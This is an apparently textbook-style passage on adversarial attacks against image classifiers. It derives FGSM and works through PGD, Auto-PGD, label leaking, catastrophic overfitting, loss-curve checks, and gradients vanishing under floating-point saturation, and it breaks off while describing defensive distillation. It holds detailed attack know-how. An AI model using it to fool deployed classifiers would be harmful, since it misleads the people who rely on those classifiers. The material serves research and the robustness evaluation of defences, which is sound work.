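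In practice, SAM takes one inner step of fixed Euclidean length along the weight gradient. In the two-pixel example, a step of length 0.1 across the nine weights and biases raises the loss from 0.880 to 0.971. SAM then computes the weight gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights, again treating the perturbation as a constant. Each update needs two backward passes, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

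*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) treats the two methods as duals and investigates whether SAM also makes a classifier more robust to changed inputs. SAM trains on the original images, so it avoids a drawback of adversarial training, whose perturbed images no longer follow the natural distribution. Adversarial training finds a perturbation for each image, while standard SAM finds one weight perturbation for the whole batch. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) approximates the effect of a separate weight perturbation for each example, with little extra computation, by giving some examples more influence over the shared one.

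SAM spreads a small change over all the weights, whereas a bit-flip attack makes a large change to very few, so robustness to one does not necessarily bring robustness to the other. Rakin and colleagues tried a more direct defence, training a network on both its normal loss and its loss after one adversarial bit flip per batch. The network became no more robust. They attributed this to the network having close to 93 million bits, among which the attack could always find others that were still vulnerable.

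## The sign step: from gradient to perturbation

The backward pass gives the attacker the slope of the loss along every pixel value, and the budget ε limits how far each value can move. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every value by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.

### The steepest step within a budget

Let g be the input gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to a linear approximation:

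L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

The dot product g · δ is the sum of g_j δ_j over all pixel values j. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes this sum as large as possible.

An l∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own, setting δ_j to ε where g_j is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Every term then equals ε|g_j|, which gives

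δ = ε sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε Σ_j |g_j| = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the l1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM this way. If the step takes a value below 0 or above 1, the attacker clips it back to the valid range. The clipped step is still the best one for the linear approximation, because each value still goes as far as it may in its better direction.

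An l2 budget limits the length of δ instead. The dot product equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points the same way as g. The best step is εg/‖g‖₂, and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, an attack of size ε in the l_p norm can raise the loss by ε times the l_q norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an l1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes, q = ∞, so the best step puts the whole budget on the pixel value with the steepest slope.

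The same number ε therefore allows very different attacks in different norms. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, classified 97.28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. FGSM with a step of 8/255 changed all 150,528 input values and cut accuracy to 22.58%. A one-step attack with an l1 budget of 8/255 changed a single value and left accuracy at 97.27%. To get a more comparable lp budget, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply the l∞ budget by d^(1/p), where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images at their original size, an l∞ budget of 8/255 then corresponds to an l1 budget of about 96.

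The l∞ step uses only the signs of the gradient. An input value with a slope of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a slope of 0.1, and multiplying the gradient by a positive constant does not change the step, so a small gradient does not weaken FGSM until its entries round to zero. If a gradient has many entries and they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the sign step still achieves √(2/π), or about 80%, of the predicted increase in loss from the best step of the same Euclidean length.

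### FGSM on the two-pixel example

At the image (0.5, 0.5), the input gradient is (0.3365, 0.2488). Both entries are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.15 brightens both pixels to 0.65. The l1 norm of the gradient is 0.5853, so the predicted increase in loss is 0.15 × 0.5853, or about 0.088.

The new logits are 1, 0.85 and 0.75. The correct class's probability falls from 0.415 to 0.379, and the loss rises by 0.091, from 0.880 to 0.971. The rise is slightly larger than predicted because the loss curves upwards.

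The classifier still predicts class 1. Brightening pixel 1 adds 0.30 to the logit of class 2, but brightening pixel 2 subtracts 0.15, so the step closes only half of the original 0.3 logit gap. FGSM would need an ε above 0.3 to change the prediction.

The FGSM perturbation (0.15, 0.15) has a Euclidean length of 0.212. An l2 step of that length brightens pixel 1 by 0.171 and pixel 2 by 0.126, and the loss reaches 0.973. The l2 step raises the loss slightly more than FGSM does because it changes the pixel with the steeper slope more, but its change to pixel 1 exceeds the l∞ budget of 0.15.

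### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit, which computes w · x from n inputs, to explain why the sign step works. Adding ε sign(w) to the inputs raises the output by ε Σ_j |w_j|, which equals εmn if m is the average magnitude of a weight. The change in the output therefore grows with n, while the l∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

Suppose a unit takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input, with weights of magnitude 0.01, and the budget is 8/255. Shifting each value by the full budget, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the output by only about 0.0003 per value, but by 0.96 in total, which could easily close a logit gap.

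Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, about half of the contributions are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a typical size of εm√n, or 0.017 in this example. The sign step produces a sum about 55 times as large, because √3,072 is about 55. The chance that a random pattern of signs matches the FGSM pattern is one in four with two pixels and about one in 10^925 with 3,072 values.

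The growth with n is slower in practice. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, a unit's weights usually get smaller as it gains inputs, because developers initialise them with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. The average size m then falls like 1/√n, so the total grows like √n, and an image with four times as many pixels is only twice as exposed. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to up to 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. After training, the average l1 norm of the gradient still grew with √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, though their accuracy on unmodified images stayed the same.

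For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step is exact. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))), where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The image affects this loss only through w · x, and the loss rises as y(w · x) falls. The step −εy sign(w) lowers y(w · x) as far as the budget allows, so no other perturbation in the budget can cause a higher loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

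With three classes, this guarantee fails even if every logit is linear. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.3, FGSM moves to (0.8, 0.8), where the loss is 1.066, but the loss is 1.130 at (0.8, 0.2), which is also within the budget. The slope of the loss along pixel 2 is positive at the original image, but it depends on the probabilities of the two rival classes. Once pixel 1 reaches 0.8, class 2 is much more probable than class 3, and the slope is −0.125.

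### One step against trained networks

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier, which has the same form as the two-pixel example but with 784 pixels and ten classes, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is large, but they argued it was fair for MNIST because the pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the perturbed digits.

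"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether random noise in training could protect a network. One maxout network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another trained with noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% without any noise. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise helped less because its effects across pixels mostly cancel, so it almost never moves an image in the direction that FGSM uses.

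Ordinary training gives no better protection today. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small convolutional network that classified 98.63% of MNIST test digits correctly. Under FGSM, its accuracy fell to 84.62% at ε = 0.10, 60.20% at 0.15, 27.89% at 0.20 and 1.72% at 0.30. The network recognised one 7 with a confidence of 0.9986, but after an FGSM step of 0.15 it classified the image as a 1 with a confidence of 0.71.

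In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) found that FGSM reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.98% to 18.72% at ε = 0.06, or about 15 brightness steps. Multi-step PGD at the same nominal budget reduced it to zero, so FGSM is only a quick first test of robustness.

### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these results that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas many researchers had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They reasoned that if a perturbation computed from a linear approximation fools a network, the network must be close to linear. They also argued that ReLU and maxout units behave linearly by design, to make training easier.

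Goodfellow et al. gave two further pieces of evidence for their linear explanation of adversarial examples. They moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits. The curves were made of long straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested a radial basis function network, which is strongly nonlinear and responds only near particular points. FGSM still gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

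In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument about dimension. They noted that the change in the output grows with n, but so does the output w · x itself, so the ratio stays the same. They trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, they needed an l2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker almost no advantage.

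This seems to contradict the results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Regularisation, which penalises large weights or gradients during training, may explain the difference. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the effect of image size shrank and eventually disappeared as they regularised more strongly. Tanay and Griffin acknowledged that their classifiers could have reached lower error rates with less regularisation.

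Tanay and Griffin's other objection is that a linear classifier can have no adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 by 100 images with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. The sign step can change its output by about 5,000ε, but the outputs for the two classes are also about 5,000 apart. The attacker therefore needs ε = 0.5, which turns the right half mid-grey and leaves a person unsure of the class too. This shows that linearity in high dimensions is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed that they arise when the boundary between classes tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

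Measurements from 2019 showed that the line between an image and its FGSM copy crosses many linear pieces of a ReLU network, whereas the linear explanation in its strictest form implies that both lie on the same piece. In normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, a line in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.78 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. For MNIST the ratio was 1.36.

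Crossing many pieces matters because their slopes vary, with gradients along the way differing from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. On CIFAR-10, PGD training also reduced the density of pieces along the FGSM direction by about a third, which agrees with Roth and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks more linear. This is some evidence against the theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

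In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 76.8% accuracy. FGSM cut its accuracy to 40.7% with a budget of 2 brightness levels out of 255, and to 36.7% with a budget of 16. The linear approximation predicts an eight times larger gain in loss from the larger step, but accuracy fell by only 4 more percentage points. Salvatore and colleagues note that it is hard to explain with the linear theory why many small steps do so much better than one large step.

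Part of the theory holds at small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the brightness range. Vulnerability tracked the average size of the gradient almost exactly, regardless of training method. The 2019 measurements used perturbations of about 3%, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The gradient probably predicts the loss well only within one or two brightness steps.

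There is also a proof for random networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a convolutional network with random weights that assigns an image to one of two classes by the sign of its output. With high probability, the following three things are true:

- The output at the image is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient there has a length of at least C.
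- The gradient changes by no more than C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

Moving that distance against the sign of the output therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3), or 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. They prove that a single gradient step succeeds with probability at least 95%, and that the distance is essentially the smallest possible. The third condition makes the network nearly linear around the image. The theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, so it does not establish how linear a trained classifier is.

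### Which label enters the loss

The original FGSM raises the cross-entropy for the true label y. An attacker could instead use the class that the model predicts for the unmodified image. The two versions differ only on images that the model misclassifies, because otherwise the predicted class is the true label.

Suppose the correct class of the two-pixel image were class 2. The classifier predicts class 1, so it is wrong before the attack. With the true label, the input gradient is (−1.66, 1.25), and a step of 0.15 moves the image to (0.35, 0.65). The classifier then predicts class 3, which is also wrong. With the predicted label, the step brightens both pixels as before, and once ε exceeds 0.3 the classifier switches to class 2, so the attack corrects the mistake. Anyone measuring robust accuracy with predicted labels should therefore count an image as an error if the model misclassifies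 it before the attack.

Kurakin and colleagues mention a third option, which replaces the single label with the model's probabilities for the unmodified image. The loss then measures how far the probabilities move from their original values. A one-step attack has to start from a slightly perturbed copy of the image, because the gradient with respect to the logits is p minus the target probabilities, which is zero at the unmodified image.

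### Label leaking

Using the true label can also make the measurement misleading. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches that were half ordinary images and half FGSM examples. It then classified 76.6% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 86.2% of FGSM images at a budget of 2 brightness steps and 88.7% at 8. The attack therefore raised accuracy by up to 12 points.

They called this effect label leaking. The perturbation depends on the true label because the backward pass starts from the vector p − e_y. In the two-pixel example, FGSM brightens both pixels if the label is class 1, darkens the first and brightens the second if it is class 2, and brightens the first and darkens the second if it is class 3. A network that sees enough of these patterns during training can learn to read the label from the perturbation and partly ignore the photograph.

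By their definition, a label has leaked if the model classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when the attack did not. The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which needs no true label. A network trained on that attack scored 77.3% on unmodified images and between 72.0% and 73.4% under attack. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

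Kurakin and colleagues then re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples. They found label leaking there too, but for only 79 of 10,000 examples at ε = 0.3. The far larger number of errors the attack caused had hidden the effect.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" advises against evaluating robustness with FGSM on the true label and recommends using the model's most likely class instead. Predicted labels are less useful for training. A network trained on FGSM examples made with predicted labels had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM with a perturbation of 16 brightness levels, only slightly above the 36.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Training on steps towards the least likely class, or towards a random class, gave about 72%. This protected only against one-step attacks, and a multi-step attack towards the least likely class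 reduced the accuracy of such a network to 1.5%.

Later work on fast adversarial training found a related failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step examples becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to "abnormal" examples, whose loss falls after the step that should raise it. A few of these appear before the collapse. For these examples, the linear approximation is so inaccurate that the gradient's signs give the wrong direction for a full step. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger hidden in its training images, with the one-step perturbation as the trigger.

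One remedy is to make the loss more linear within the budget. *SORA* (2026) describes a penalty called ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. ELLE picks two random points within the budget around an image and a third point on the line between them. It compares the loss at the third point with the value that a straight line between the other two losses would give, and adds the squared difference to the training loss. Computing the penalty takes three forward passes.

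## Repeated steps on the same loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is certain to find the best perturbation only if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. On a curved loss, the gradient changes along the way, so the attacker does better by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

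Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured curvature by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two directions are unrelated. They tracked this cosine while training a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. At first, PGD's many steps gained little over FGSM's single step, and the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. Catastrophic overfitting began around the 23rd pass through the data, and the cosine fell sharply. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

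On such a network, a longer step can reduce accuracy less than a shorter one. *SORA* plots FGSM accuracy against ε for a network that collapsed in this way after training at 8/255. Accuracy drops sharply for a step of 2/255 but stays high for 6/255.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD replaces the single long step with a loop. For an l∞ budget, one run goes as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
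2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and clip to the range from 0 to 1 again.
5. Save the new image if it is the best so far, then go back to the second step.

In symbols, the update is

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α sign(∇_x L(x^t, y)))

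where Π is the projection in the fourth step. The attacker is climbing, and the word "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. For an l2 budget, the l2 step replaces the sign step, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε.

The two-pixel example shows why the random start matters. With ε = 0.3, α = 0.1 and no random start, both gradient entries are positive at every step, so PGD moves through (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.8) and stays there. FGSM reaches the same corner, where classes 1 and 2 are tied.

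Now suppose the random start is (0.65, 0.40), where the loss is 0.947 and the second gradient entry is already negative. The first step leads to (0.75, 0.30), where the loss is 1.044. The second step would lead to (0.85, 0.20), but the projection brings it back to (0.80, 0.20). The loss there is 1.130, the highest in the allowed square, and the classifier predicts class 2.

About 22% of random starts end at this best corner. Another 16% end at (0.2, 0.8), where the loss is 1.082 and the answer is class 3, and the other 62% end at the tie. Ten independent starts have a 92% chance of finding the best corner at least once, which is why attackers run PGD several times and keep the worst result for each image.

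All the end points here are corners of the square, which FGSM could also have reached in one step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether this holds for real networks by training one on PGD perturbations pushed out to the nearest corner. It was as robust as a network trained on ordinary PGD examples (50.6% against 50.5%). PGD's advantage seems to come from choosing a better corner, not from reaching points inside the square.

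A run with very small steps may never reach the edge of the budget, because after n steps no value can have moved further than nα. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes an evaluation of cybersecurity classifiers in which PGD was weaker than FGSM at a step size of 0.01. PGD grew steadily stronger as the steps got longer, and it overtook FGSM from about 0.05. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 brightness levels for a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven such steps, and the 45.8% given earlier against twenty.

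Leaving out the fifth step, saving the best image, can ruin an evaluation. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image of the run even when the classifier got that image right but had got an earlier one wrong. The paper calls this a silent success. In the original evaluations of two defences with very noisy gradients, it affected 23% and 33% of the images.

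### PGD as a stand-in for other attackers

Mądry and colleagues argued that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand any other attack that uses only first-order information, meaning the loss and its gradient with respect to the input.

Madry et al. started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The end points were about as far apart as two random points within the perturbation budget. Along the line between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

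If runs started from all over the allowed region reach nearly the same loss, another method that follows the same gradients probably won't get much higher. Mądry and colleagues offered this as a conjecture. They compared it to cryptography, where security against attackers with limited resources is also considered enough, and acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The conjecture assumes a fixed loss, so it doesn't cover an attacker who differentiates some other function of the logits.

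Even when the losses cluster, restarts change the measured accuracy. Against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 91.8% with one start and 89.3% with twenty. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect for a CIFAR-10 network. Raising the number of steps to 100 only lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, measured on 1,000 test images. Some images are so close to the decision boundary that a slightly better run is enough to change the network's prediction.

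On some networks the losses don't cluster. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. An MNIST network trained with one of these, logit squeezing, had 70.6% accuracy under PGD with the usual 40 steps of size 0.01. More and larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%. For some images, the loss rose enough to cause a misclassification from only a few starting points.

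This counts against the idea that one standard PGD run is enough, but less against the conjecture itself, since the attack that broke the defence was still PGD. A single run of a gradient-free attack left the same network at 54.1%. The clustering seems to be a property of the networks that Mądry and colleagues examined, and an evaluator can't assume it for a new defence.

### Auto-PGD

Mosbach and colleagues recommended searching over many step sizes and step counts for every network. Croce and Hein wanted to make this search unnecessary. They objected that ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size and does not adapt to the number of steps left or to whether the loss is rising. In their version, Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps.

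The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. From any starting point, a step of this size takes every value with a non-zero gradient to one edge of its range (or to 0 or 1). Such long steps let the attack explore widely, but they would also throw it from edge to edge, so Auto-PGD adds momentum. From the second update on, it computes the ordinary projected step z and then combines it with the previous move:

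x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + 0.75 (z − x^t) + 0.25 (x^t − x^(t−1)))

Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, and one pixel value is 3 levels above its original, up from 1 level at the previous step. Its gradient is positive, so a step of 16 would take it to 19, which the projection cuts to 8. The new position is 3 + 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25 levels above the original.

At fixed checkpoints Auto-PGD reviews the step size. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and the gaps then shrink by 3 percentage points each time until they reach 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two things has happened:

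- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss found has not improved since.

The first condition detects a step size that is too large, because such steps keep overshooting regions of higher loss. If fewer than 17 of the first 22 updates raise the loss, the attack halves the step size. The second condition detects cycles, in which many updates raise the loss but only regain what others lost. After each halving, the attack restarts from the best image found so far, because a shorter step searches a smaller area, which should be around the best candidate. Halving at every checkpoint up to step 93 would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/64.

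Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. All the attacks maximised cross-entropy, with 100 steps and five restarts, on 43 networks with l∞ defences. Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six PGD settings on 32 of the 43 networks. This is a demanding comparison because the best setting varied between networks, and an evaluator would have to run all six to find it.

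Auto-PGD's gains were mostly small. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single setting, which was momentum with a step of ε/4. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 44.56% and 44.81%. Where Auto-PGD did much worse than another setting, the better one was usually a fixed step of 2ε. On one such network, robust accuracy was 61.03% with that step and 67.77% under Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so badly that very long steps work as an informed random search. Auto-PGD is at a disadvantage there because it shortens its steps when progress stalls.

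Later comparisons agree that repeated steps matter a lot and the step-size schedule somewhat less. *AttackBench* (2024) scores an attack from 0 to 100 by how close it comes to the smallest successful perturbations found by any attack in the benchmark. On five CIFAR-10 networks with l∞ perturbations, FGSM scored 62.9, its plain iterated form 94.6 and Auto-PGD 97.5. None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size. One library's version of Auto-PGD scored only 77.5 because by default it ran from five random starting points instead of one, which used up its allowance of forward and backward passes. Auto-PGD is still commonly used to test new defences, including the one in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

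### Reading a loss curve

Plotting the loss against the step number is an easy way to check an attack. If the curve is still climbing at the last step, the attacker stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues turned this into a test that fails when the best loss so far has changed by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps. They applied it to a defence whose developers had used only ten steps of PGD, and the test failed on every image. With 100 steps, the defence's measured accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

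A flat loss curve is much weaker evidence. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with a range of fixed step sizes, the loss soon levelled off, but Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on the same networks. The loss can level off because a fixed step is too long to settle on a peak.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether the shape of the loss curve indicates how robust a network is. The study used three copies of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. One was trained normally and the other two adversarially, with l∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each of 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly, Durgule ran a 20-step PGD attack from one random starting point, with ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.025, and recorded the cross-entropy at each step.

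In all three networks the average loss rose during the early steps and levelled off before the twentieth. It rose fast in the ordinary network and slowly in the other two, whose curves were nearly the same. Those two had final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes from this that average loss curves do not reliably separate strong networks from weak ones.

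The comparison mixes two budgets, however. The loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, and at that budget the robust accuracies were close too:

| Training | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Similar losses therefore went with similar accuracies, as expected. The experiment does show that a curve recorded at one budget gives little information about another budget. Durgule also found that the step at which the classifier first gave a wrong answer separated the networks more clearly. The ordinary network misclassified most images at the first update, while the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. The study covers one dataset and one small architecture.

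More generally, average loss is an unreliable guide to accuracy. If every image had a loss of 0.4, the classifier would get them all right, because any loss below log 2 guarantees a correct answer. But the same average could come from 85% of images with a loss of 0.2 and 15% with a loss of about 1.5, and the classifier would probably get many of that 15% wrong.

Pintor and colleagues give the clearest case of a loss curve that levels off even though the attack has missed a wrong answer. They ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on five defended networks from RobustBench and removed the limit on the perturbation, so the attack could turn the photograph into any image. Wrong answers must then exist, since the allowed images include photographs of every other class. The attack still failed on two to four of the ten images they tried for each network, although it had passed the convergence test in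 the ordinary runs at 8/255.

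## When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A loss curve can also stay flat from the first step because the computed input gradient is exactly zero. This can happen when the classifier is saturated, meaning that the softmax gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum with one term for each incorrect class, and each term's weight is the probability the model assigns to that class. If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least Δ, each of these probabilities is at most exp(−Δ), so with K classes the weights sum to at most (K − 1) exp(−Δ). For a ten-class classifier, this bound is about 0.06 when Δ = 5, 0.0004 when Δ = 10 and 2 × 10⁻⁸ when Δ = 20.

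FGSM and PGD with an l∞ budget use only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient alone does not harm them. In the two-pixel example, a larger logit scale would even help the attacker if numerical precision were unlimited. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 shifts almost all the weight to class 2, so the exact gradient points along (2, −1). An FGSM step of 0.15 would move the image to (0.65, 0.35), where class 2 has a logit of 1,150 and class 1 has 1,000. With the original logits, FGSM needed an ε above 0.3 to change the predicted class.

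The harm comes from rounding.

### Where 32-bit numbers run out

Most attacks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. The smallest such number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. Suppose one rival dominates the others. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_y) gives

p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

The sum in the denominator rounds to 1 when exp(−Δ) is at most 2⁻²⁴, which is half the spacing between 1 and the next larger single-precision number. This happens once the gap Δ reaches 24 × log 2, or about 16.6. The computed p_y is then exactly 1, so the correct class's entry in p − e_y is 0 when it should be slightly negative.

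The rivals' entries last much longer, because floating-point numbers are far more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. The smallest positive 32-bit number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so exp(−Δ) drops out of range at a gap of 149 × log 2, or about 103. Past that point every entry is zero. Yu and colleagues give this limit for three number formats, and the same reasoning about significant digits gives the limit for the correct class's entry:

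| Format | Gap at which the correct class's entry becomes 0 | Gap at which every entry becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 |

These thresholds are approximate. They shift a little with the order of the calculations, and later multiplications in the backward pass can turn a nonzero entry into zero at a smaller gap. The correct class's entry also loses accuracy before it reaches zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding p_y can change p_y − 1 by up to 4% at a gap of 14 and by about 25% at a gap of 16.

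Between gaps of about 17 and 103, the gradient is not zero but may point the wrong way. The backward pass starts from the rivals' probabilities alone, so the attacker raises the rivals' logits and ignores the effect on the correct class's logit. The two-pixel example shows the damage if the classifier adds x_1 + x_2 to every logit and then multiplies the results by 100. The gap is now 30. The added amount should cancel, leaving a gradient along (2, −1), and FGSM with ε = 0.15 should brighten pixel 1, darken pixel 2 and succeed. But the cancellation needs the correct class's term, which has rounded to zero. The computed gradient is

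100 × [p_2 × (3, 0) + p_3 × (0, 3)]

Both entries are positive, so FGSM brightens both pixels and stops at (0.65, 0.65), where the classifier still answers class 1.

### The two-pixel example at 1,000 times the scale

Multiplying the original logits by 1,000 gives 1,000, 700 and 600, and the classifier still makes the same decision on every image. The exponential of 1,000 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so software normally subtracts the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating. The exponentials are then 1, exp(−300) and exp(−400). The last two are far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, since even exp(−300) is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹.

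The computed probabilities are therefore exactly 1, 0 and 0, and p − e_y is (0, 0, 0). The backward pass multiplies these zeros by the weights and returns an input gradient of (0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged for any ε.

Repeating the step does not help, since PGD computes the same zero gradient each time. A random start might help, but with ε = 0.15 only about 24% of starting points are close enough to a boundary, or far enough across it, to give a non-zero gradient. PGD never moves from the other 76%. An evaluator who trusted this attack would call the classifier robust, although changing each pixel by just over 0.1 is enough to fool it.

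The attack would work here in 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent exp(−300). The correct class's entry would round to zero, but that wouldn't affect the attack because the class 1 logit doesn't depend on the pixels.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of saturation comes from a defence called defensive distillation, which Papernot and four co-authors published in 2016. Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a constant T, called the temperature, that divides the logits before the softmax:

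1. Train a first network with its logits divided by T.
2. Run it on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities. An image of a 7 might get 0.8 for "7" and 0.2 for "1".
3. Train a second network on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature T.
4. Put the second network into use with T = 1.

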